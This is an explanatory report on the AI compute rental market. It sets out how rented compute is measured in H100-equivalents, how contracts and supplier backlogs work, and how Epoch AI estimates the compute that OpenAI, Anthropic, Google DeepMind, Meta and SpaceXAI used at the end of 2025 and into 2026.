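# The largest buyers of rented AI compute, and how concentrated that buying has become

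## What does it mean to rent AI compute, and who counts as a buyer?

AI compute is computing capacity on chips built for artificial intelligence. Developers need it for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the model for users. Most developers own few of the chips they use and pay cloud companies for access to the rest. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both rent compute this way, and each has signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

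### Chips, clusters and gigawatts

An AI chip mostly multiplies large grids of numbers, running thousands of operations at once. The main families in this market are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium, though people in the industry often call all of them GPUs. A lab can spread its work across them, as Anthropic does by training and running Claude on all three.

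A frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, is far too large for one chip, so operators connect thousands of chips into a cluster, with a network fast enough for them to work on a single job. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Newer sites are much larger. At a campus in Abilene, Texas, each of eight buildings can hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's later GB200 chips on one network.

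A GB200 does far more work than an H100, so counting chips is a misleading way to measure compute. The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks who owns and uses AI compute, instead converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e). Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion per second. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds. These figures come from specification sheets, so they don't account for how well the software uses a chip or how often the chip sits idle.

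Companies tend to announce capacity in gigawatts (billions of watts). The figure usually means IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling and other overheads. An H100 with its share of the surrounding IT equipment draws roughly 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt can power nearly 700,000 of them. It can power only about 480,000 GB200s, but those do as much computing as 1.2 million H100s. Some announcements instead give the power of the whole facility, which Epoch AI takes to be 1.1 to 1.7 times the IT power.

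### Why labs rent

Renting AI compute lets a company leave the large upfront cost of building data centers to the cloud company and its lenders. OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026 and reported just $46 million of capital spending for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. It also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, most of them long-term deals for chips and data centers.

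Renting is also faster, because other firms already hold the chips and the sites with power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026), the five big US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Younger firms known as neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the largest, mainly rent out AI chips. Even these firms seldom wait for their own buildings. *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai, profiled six of them and found that they leased nearly all the space they were operating in 2026, while the gigawatt-scale campuses they owned would first get power in 2027 or later.

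Labs pay extra for the convenience of renting. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an hour of H100-equivalent compute costs Google less than half of what a lab pays for Nvidia chips in the cloud, partly because Google uses its own chip designs and partly because it doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. A lab's supplier may also be its competitor. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs".

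### From chip maker to user

Nvidia designed and sold each GB200 at Abilene. A developer called Crusoe built the campus, but in October 2024, almost a year before the site went live, it sold 92.3% of the joint venture behind the project to the real-estate arm of Blue Owl, an investment firm. Oracle has a 15-year lease on the site and supplies and installs the chips. OpenAI pays Oracle for the capacity and runs its models there.

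The chain can be longer. Ionic Digital owns a former bitcoin mine with a large power connection in Ward County, Texas. It has leased the site to Nscale, a neocloud, which announced that it would install about 104,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and supply the capacity to Microsoft. Microsoft can use the chips for its own products or rent them to others. measuredai reports that Nvidia also guaranteed the first five years of Nscale's rent, up to $860.3 million, because lenders would not finance the construction based only on such a young company's promise to pay. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the lease.

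| Role | Abilene | Ward County |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Landlord | Blue Owl, with Crusoe as minority partner | Ionic Digital |
| Cloud company that holds the chips | Oracle | Nscale |
| Renter | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| User | OpenAI | Microsoft or its customers |

The owner of a chip is the firm that holds it, the renter is the firm that pays for access, and the user is the firm whose models run on it. Published tallies differ in which of these they count. Epoch AI's ranking of owners credits a rented chip to the cloud company, according to its *FAQ*, while its ranking of users credits the same chip to the lab. A TPU that Google rents to Anthropic therefore adds to Google's total in the first ranking and to Anthropic's in the second. Both measures are inexact, because outside investors may have a legal stake in chips that Epoch AI assigns to a technology company,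 and a lab is counted as using any chip at its disposal, even if it is idle.

People in the industry usually speak of "buying" and "selling" compute rather than "renting" it, so a firm can be called one of the world's largest buyers of compute while owning hardly any chips.

### Hours, reservations and promises

Cloud companies mainly sell compute on demand or through long-term commitments. On-demand customers pay for the hours they use and can stop at any time. Under a commitment, a customer reserves a fixed amount of capacity for years. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its customers generally make commitments, and its committed contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025.

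Labs accept such long terms because they want thousands of connected chips ready by a certain date, and these are hard to find on an hourly market. They also face rising prices. The price of an H100 on a one-year rental rose from about $1.95 an hour in May 2025 to $2.65 a year later, according to an index by the research firm SemiAnalysis. At the later price, renting a cluster the size of the one that trained Llama 3 405B would cost about $370 million a year.

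CoreWeave's long contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. This matters to CoreWeave's lenders as much as to CoreWeave, because the company buys most of its chips and equipment with debt, and the customers' commitments to pay support the loans.

A commitment is a sum that a buyer has agreed to spend in future, and some commitments are much more binding than others. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) distinguishes several kinds in Anthropic's IPO filing. Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 "regardless of actual usage". It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, but from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. A further $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity is only an estimate, which depends on delivery, pricing and other factors.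 Fortune's headline figure of $567 billion includes the top of that estimate, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic must pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays even the firm minimums only as the clouds deliver capacity.

Suppliers report the other side of these contracts as backlog, the value of signed business they have yet to deliver. The accounting term is remaining performance obligations, and CoreWeave had $60.7 billion of them at the end of 2025. Its "revenue backlog" was $66.8 billion, about 13 times its revenue for the year. This figure is larger because it also includes revenue the company expects under committed contracts if it delivers the capacity, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*. A buyer's commitment and a supplier's backlog often describe the same contract, so adding them together counts it twice.

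### Four hard cases

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, uses an enormous amount of compute but rents none, because its parent company allocates chips to it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the use of about 46% of Google's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 32% to 67%. Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX that was formerly xAI, are in much the same position. A ranking of renters will therefore understate how much compute these labs use. Their parent companies can still be renters. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month starting in October 2026, and it counts as the buyer whichever of its divisions uses them.

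Resale creates a different problem, double counting. Suppose Microsoft rents 100,000 chips from a neocloud and uses them to supply OpenAI. Adding Microsoft's contract with the neocloud to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gives 200,000 rented chips, but only 100,000 exist. Epoch AI confirms that Microsoft rents some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers. It does not name those customers, so using OpenAI in the example is a guess, but a reasonable one given how much OpenAI rents from Microsoft.

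Both firms in the example pay another company for compute, so both belong in a list of buyers. An estimate of the whole market, however, should count each chip once, under the last firm in the chain that pays for it as compute. Including building leases can also cause double counting. Ionic's lease with Nscale, worth about $2.6 billion, covers a powered site with no chips. Nscale presumably recovers that rent from what it charges Microsoft, so adding the lease to Microsoft's payments would count some of the same money twice.

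In the third case, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own customers access to the labs' models. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, it is not obvious who has rented the chips. The labs have also accounted for these sales differently. *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026) gives the example of a customer who spends $1 on a model through a cloud partner. Anthropic counted the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counted only its 20-cent share. The accounting treatment depends on which company is the principal in the sale and which is the agent. An accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) says this depends on who controls the relationship with the client and who is responsible for delivering the product.

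When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting, so it includes this hosted compute in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's. Defining the buyer as whoever pays for the compute gives the same result.

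That choice somewhat favours Anthropic in a comparison with OpenAI. Hosted sales used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the compute Microsoft used to host OpenAI's models may have equalled as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. The size of Anthropic's hosted business is disputed. A person familiar with its finances told Axios that counting only Anthropic's share of hosted sales, after the clouds' cut, would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%. OpenAI, a competitor, put the reduction at about a quarter, though it may have subtracted the cost of the compute as well as the clouds' cut.

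Hosted compute could fairly be counted under the lab in both cases, since it runs the lab's models and has earned the lab money. It could also be left out in both, since the lab may have no power to move those chips to research. The argument for counting it is now somewhat weaker for OpenAI, because Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue under an agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April. The agreement also lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud, and how to count the compute behind those sales will depend on who pays for the chips.

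A company that leases an entire data center is still renting compute. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX still owns the chips, and either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's IPO filing (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Leasing the chips themselves comes closer to ownership. Epoch AI describes a company called AI XPV Platform that borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lessor exists to finance equipment and is not a typical cloud company, but Anthropic still counts as a buyer of that compute because it pays another firm for chips it does not own. CoreWeave, by contrast, leases nearly all of its 49 data centers but fills them with its own GPUs, so it rents floor space and power rather than compute.

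A buyer is the firm that pays another company for AI compute, regardless of the contract's form or whose models run on the chips.

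## How is a firm's rented compute estimated?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish counts of the chips they rent. Outsiders infer the number from the power a lab uses, its spending on cloud computing, the size of particular data centers and the accounts of its suppliers. In September 2026 Epoch AI combined these kinds of evidence to estimate the compute of five frontier labs, and published its method in enough detail to follow step by step.

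Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each of these a range of plausible values. A program picks a random value from each range, calculates the lab's compute, and repeats this many times. The headline estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval contains the middle 90% of results. The interval reflects only the uncertainty included in the model, so a wrong assumption elsewhere could easily put the true figure outside it.

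### From power to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its power capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To turn 1.9 GW into a number of chips, we need to know how much of it was IT power and which chips it powered.

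OpenAI appears to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so each could be off by up to 50 megawatts. That is small relative to 1.9 GW but a quarter of the 2023 figure. A more serious uncertainty is whether OpenAI meant IT power or the power of whole facilities. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% chance, because technology companies usually quote it and because the alternative could leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which seems surprisingly low. In the other 10% of cases, the model reduces the figure to account for the facilities' overheads. The model also allows for error in OpenAI's number, leaning slightly towards more capacity. After these adjustments, the median is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291.

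OpenAI has not disclosed which chips make up this capacity. It rented mainly Nvidia GPUs in 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's deals for AMD, Amazon and Broadcom chips had not yet added much. The model also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the ones Nvidia was selling at the time. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when H100s made up 60% of Nvidia's sales, measured by the power they need, and A100s made up the other 40%, the model would count 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s. Chips added in earlier years stay in the total because OpenAI rents on multi-year contracts. Nvidia's sales mix is also an estimate, based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

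The next step is to divide each chip type's share of the power by the power one chip needs. A server with H100s draws 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds about 14% for other IT equipment, for a total of roughly 1,450 watts. The H100 itself is rated at only 700 watts. A data center draws roughly double the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so dividing its power by the chip's rating would give about twice the actual number of chips.

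The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips. With 1,950 megawatts, OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s and about 2.4 million if they were all GB200s. Where it fell between these figures depends partly on the deployment lag, the time between Nvidia recording a sale and the chip coming into use. Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, around the end of 2024, so a longer lag would mean that OpenAI had fewer Blackwells by December 2025.

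Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters, but there is little evidence for that range. CoreWeave once said installation took about three months and later said it happened "within weeks". Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 deployments for months in early 2025.

The final estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The same method gives about 385,000 for the end of 2024. By these estimates, OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025 while its power roughly tripled, because newer chips deliver more compute per watt. The 2025 estimate would be too low if OpenAI got more than an average share of the newest chips. This is plausible for such a large customer, especially one using a campus full of GB200s at Abilene, but there is no public breakdown of its fleet to confirm it.

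### From spending to chips

There is no public power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI starts its estimate from the company's cloud spending. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025.

These totals cover whole years, but the goal is to estimate how much compute Anthropic had on December 31. A company growing this fast spends far more in December than in January. If spending grew smoothly from one year's total to the next, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI thinks more of the growth probably came late in 2025, which would make the rate at the start of that year lower, and its median estimate is $3.58 billion a year.

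Dividing this by the cost of renting one H100e for a year gives the amount of compute. The assumed price is $1.95 an hour, and a year has 8,760 hours:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

Counting every hour of the year is reasonable because customers with long-term contracts pay for reserved capacity around the clock. The hourly price is less certain. One-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less than that because it had longer contracts and used cheaper TPUs and Trainium chips. But its bill may have included services other than chips, which would raise the apparent price. At $1.50 an hour, the same spending would rent about 272,000 H100e, and at $2.50, about 163,000. The 90% interval, from 145,000 to 298,000, also allows for errors in the reported spending.

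Those errors could be significant. According to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its 2025 total on training, which leaves about $2.7 billion for inference. The underlying reports date from December 2025, before Anthropic closed its books for the year.

The spending method can be tested on OpenAI, because its power and spending are both partly public. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025.

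| OpenAI's compute | Estimate from power (90% interval) | Estimate from spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 385,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million H100e (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) |

The power and spending methods nearly agree for 2025. For 2024, the spending method's estimate is about a third higher, and its median lies above the top of the power method's interval, although the intervals overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimates because OpenAI disclosed its power at specific dates, whereas the spending method requires guessing how spending changed within each year.

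The agreement for 2025 is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because spending data helped determine which version of the power model was used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an earlier and more tentative version of this work, read OpenAI's gigawatts as IT power partly because the result fitted better with an estimate from spending.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, offer a rough check on the $16.3 billion. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. That is a little under $17 billion, so the cloud figure is at least about the right size. The match can't be exact, because some of the money may have paid for things other than compute and OpenAI had other cloud suppliers.

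Official figures for Anthropic have begun to replace press reports. The company's IPO filing became public more than seven weeks after Epoch AI released its estimates on September 3, 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Earlier press reports had suggested nearly the same total, with about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. This match makes the reported totals for 2024 and 2025 somewhat more credible, though the filing's category may be broader than cloud compute.

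Even with better spending data, estimating a firm's rented compute requires knowing the price it paid, which became harder in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its costs for that quarter included $5 billion of short-term compute, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Compute rented at short notice in a tight market can cost much more than compute reserved years ahead.

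Google's deal with SpaceX, at $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, shows how large the error can be. If the chips are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and the price is roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. Someone who knew only the payment and assumed $1.95 would infer about 650,000 H100e, more than twice the real amount. SemiAnalysis found much lower prices for multi-year contracts in August 2025, equivalent to $1.30 to $1.60. An estimate for late 2026 would need separate prices for long-term and short-term rentals, but labs rarely disclose how much compute they get under each.

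### Counting the chips at Project Rainier

In a memo to its investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of compute at the end of 2025, compared with 1.9 GW for OpenAI itself. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing investors that its rival was behind, and it may not have known the true figure. After the memo leaked, Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* presented the estimate as a number that Anthropic had reported itself.

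Epoch AI uses the 1.4 GW figure but widens the range to between 1.0 and 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of the power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, at about 977. Multiplying the average of 865 by the median power of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. Its cloud bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but according to the memo it had almost three-quarters of OpenAI's power. If Anthropic had 42% of OpenAI's compute, it had only about 730,000 H100e, which is below the interval. The spending and power figures could both be right, because Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and paid for only a few months of it, and it may have paid less per chip than OpenAI did.

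One way to choose between them is to count chips at sites Anthropic is known to use. The most important is Project Rainier, Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips (470,000 H100e) at the end of 2025, with more than 600 megawatts of IT power. According to many reports, Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, so Anthropic is presumably its only user or by far its largest. Amazon also has a data center in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst attributes that site to Anthropic too, but there is less evidence for this.

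These two sites suggest that Anthropic was renting between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e in Trainium chips alone. It also rented large numbers of Nvidia GPUs and TPUs from Amazon and Google. If the Mississippi site was Anthropic's, a total of 730,000 would leave only about 60,000 H100e for those other chips, which is hard to believe. Project Rainier is therefore good evidence that the simple spending comparison gives too low a number. But it does not establish the 1.19 million, because that total requires around half a million H100e at places where nobody has published a count.

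Amazon's disclosures provide another check. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW ran on Trainium2, Anthropic had about 58% of those chips, a plausible share for the largest outside customer. Raising Trainium2's share of Anthropic's fleet from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. An error in OpenAI's guess that Anthropic had 1.4 GW would change the estimate far more.

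Counting by site works best when one lab uses whole campuses, which is why Epoch AI is fairly confident about SpaceXAI. SpaceX has disclosed many of the chip counts at its two Colossus campuses, and Epoch AI also follows construction with satellite images. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 30,000 Blackwells, together about 276,000 H100e. The timing is still uncertain for a second group of 110,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, which came online some time between late 2025 and April 2026. In its model, Epoch AI assigns a one-in-three chance that some of them were running by December 31.

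The method is less useful for OpenAI. Abilene was the only operating campus in OpenAI's Stargate data center program, and it was less powerful than Rainier's Indiana campus. Most of OpenAI's chips were elsewhere, in data centers belonging to several cloud companies. A satellite image can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not which of a cloud company's customers is using the chips inside.

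### What suppliers' filings can and cannot show

US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. These disclosures can give an upper limit on how much compute another customer is renting. In the first quarter of 2026, only two customers passed 10% of CoreWeave's revenue of about $2 billion, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid CoreWeave less than about $200 million that quarter, or $800 million at an annual rate. Meta's main contract with CoreWeave averages $2.3 billion a year, so CoreWeave had not yet delivered most of the capacity. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for Meta, $800 million a year would rent fewer than 70,000 H100e.

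But a 10% disclosure covers only one supplier, so a large renter could stay below the threshold at several. It also identifies the firm that pays, which may rent the chips to someone else, as Microsoft does.

Nvidia's disclosures are even harder to interpret. Nvidia often sells through companies that assemble servers, so a large direct customer may never run an AI model. It also reports how much of its data center revenue comes from its biggest final customers, but it has changed which companies it counts. For much of 2025 it attributed about 50% to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026 it attributed "slightly over 50%" to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. With Meta included, the earlier figure would have been about 60%, so these customers' share fell even though the reported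 percentages are similar.

None of these percentages is for OpenAI, because it rents Nvidia's chips from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 says that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue by purchasing cloud services. OpenAI describes itself in those words, so Epoch AI is confident that Nvidia meant OpenAI. But it isn't clear whether "meaningful" meant more than 10%, so the sentence can't be used to estimate how many chips OpenAI rents.

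A supplier's backlog shows how much its customers have committed to spend, and a rising backlog is good evidence that they expect to rent more. The backlog doesn't show how many chips they are using now, and converting it to an annual amount requires the length of each contract. For example, Meta reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $20 billion, but the duration is not public. That would be $3.3 billion a year over six years, but only $2 billion a year over ten.

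Comparing the backlogs of different suppliers is harder, because companies choose different measures. CoreWeave alone reported two totals for the end of 2025, about $6 billion apart. Microsoft and Oracle also sell software and ordinary cloud services, so their backlogs can include much business unrelated to AI chips. Backlog also depends on contract length, so a supplier with ten-year contracts will report twice the backlog of one with five-year contracts, even if both rent out the same number of chips at the same price.

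Some very large rentals may barely appear in a supplier's backlog. Because Anthropic can cancel its agreement with SpaceX from early 2027, SpaceX may not be able to include later payments in its backlog. US accounting rules also let companies leave out contracts with an original term of a year or less, so much of the short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 may never have been in any supplier's reported backlog. Backlog figures are most useful for following one supplier over time, as long as it keeps the same definition.

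### Dividing up Google's and Meta's chips

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs get most of their compute from their parent companies, so there is no rental bill to work from. Epoch AI instead estimates how many chips each parent owns and then how many of them its lab can use.

Estimates of how many chips a parent company owns are uncertain but have some evidence behind them. To estimate purchases of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's disclosures about its largest customers as a group, then divides the revenue among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. For example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Without that increase, the estimates would have implied that Nvidia chips were a shrinking share of Meta's capital spending during an AI boom.

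Some of these chips were not yet running. Companies worldwide had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. The model for Google assumes that 69% of the company's 5 million H100e, or about 3.4 million, were running.

Google's chief financial officer said around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. The cloud half includes businesses' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, and chips that Google rents to customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half. The average is 46% of Google's machine-learning compute, or about 1.58 million H100e, with an interval from 1.01 million to 2.55 million.

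The 35% estimate rests partly on a comparison with other labs. Epoch AI believes that Google sells less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI does, so Google probably needed less than 1 million H100e for those sales. Any error in the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore carry over into the estimate for DeepMind.

The 57% figure draws on Alphabet's accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent almost $17 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development, and Google's compute is cheaper. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone used roughly 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud business, because Gemini's consumer products could easily use the remaining 10% or so, leaving nothing for advertising, maps and Google's other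 services.

The estimate for Meta depends even more on judgement. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Many of these ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assigns about half of the running compute to Meta's AI lab, based partly on SemiAnalysis's models and partly on offhand remarks in a podcast, and describes its range as "vibe-sy". It adds about 91,000 H100e that Meta may have been renting, although it allows a 25% chance that none of this was active yet. The total is just under 1 million H100e.

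Rented chips were thus less than a tenth of the estimated total for Meta's lab, so the estimate depends mostly on how Meta divided the chips it owned. The lab's estimated share of those chips ranges from 33% to 80%, or from about 570,000 to nearly 1.4 million H100e.

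## Who rents the most AI compute now?

OpenAI probably rents more AI compute than any other company, and Anthropic is second. They held those places at the end of 2025, the latest date with estimates of how much compute each lab was using. They also rank first and second by likely spending in 2026 and by the value of their signed contracts. The size of OpenAI's lead depends heavily on the measure. It had almost 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but its contracts are worth only about 9% more.

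### Compute in use at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's estimates rank the five frontier labs as follows. The last column leaves out chips that a lab's parent company owns.

| Lab | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% interval | Rented compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | none |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | nearly all |
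| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | about 0.09 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | at most about 0.06 million |

Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, although its median estimate was lower. Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips, so the interval for DeepMind extends well above and well below OpenAI's estimate. A year earlier, the median estimate for DeepMind was the higher of the two, at about 420,000 H100e compared with 385,000 for OpenAI.

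This uncertainty doesn't affect the ranking of renters, because DeepMind uses Google's own chips. Meta's lab also drops, from about 1 million H100e in total to 91,000 rented, with an interval of zero to 279,000. Meta signed several large cloud contracts in the second half of 2025, but its suppliers had probably delivered little of that capacity by December.

Most of SpaceXAI's chips were in SpaceX's own Colossus data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had about 61,000 H100e elsewhere, including cloud rentals and possibly some smaller sites of its own, but there is little evidence for this number. The lab rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle in 2024 to train its Grok 2 model, and may have kept renting them. SpaceX disclosed that its costs for "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but it did not separate cloud rentals from the cost of running its own sites.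 Epoch AI guesses that the lab was spending $1 billion to $2 billion a year on cloud compute, which would rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour.

The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. This is partly because OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was more than twice Anthropic's, and OpenAI had raised more money.

Microsoft, which is not on this list, was probably the third-largest renter. CoreWeave got 72% of its 2025 revenue, about $3.7 billion, from a single customer that was almost certainly Microsoft. That is enough to rent more than 200,000 H100e for the year at $1.95 an hour, over twice the estimate for Meta. Microsoft may have used many of these chips to supply OpenAI, in which case OpenAI's total already includes them.

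The statement in Nvidia's annual report about "one AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, gives some independent support for ranking OpenAI first. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so OpenAI's fleet would have been up to 13% of that total. It would make sense for Nvidia to mention a buyer of that size.

Nvidia's disclosure is weaker evidence that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic relied heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, so it could have rented nearly as much compute as OpenAI while generating much less revenue for Nvidia.

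These estimates are almost a year old, and both labs have grown quickly since. Anthropic began renting Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100e, in May 2026. Project Rainier's Indiana campus gained about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year. Adding both to Anthropic's 2025 estimate gives 1.67 million H100e, close to what OpenAI had in December 2025. Anthropic's actual total in mid-2026 was probably higher, because it also rented part of Colossus 2 and expanded with other suppliers.

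OpenAI was growing too. Epoch AI has no formal forecast for the end of 2026, but it thinks OpenAI's planned spending would more than triple the lab's compute, to over 5 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. If those forecasts are right, the two labs now have roughly equal compute. But no published estimate for late 2026 is as detailed as those for 2025.

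### Spending in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic has published actual costs for much of the year, but OpenAI has not.

| Compute spending | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| First half of 2026 | not public | $8.9 billion |
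| Third quarter of 2026 | not public | nearly $10 billion |
| Plan for all of 2026 | about $50 billion | not public |
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | not public | $70.7 billion |

Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To reach $50 billion for the year, it would need to spend $31 billion in the fourth quarter, more than three times as much as in the third. OpenAI will therefore almost certainly spend more in 2026, unless it has fallen far short of its plan.

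One account of Anthropic's IPO filing implies higher spending. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half and $9.7 billion for research and development computing and infrastructure. The total is $12.1 billion, while other coverage of the same filing gives $8.9 billion, which fits earlier press reports. Even at the higher figure, Anthropic would have spent only about $22 billion in nine months.

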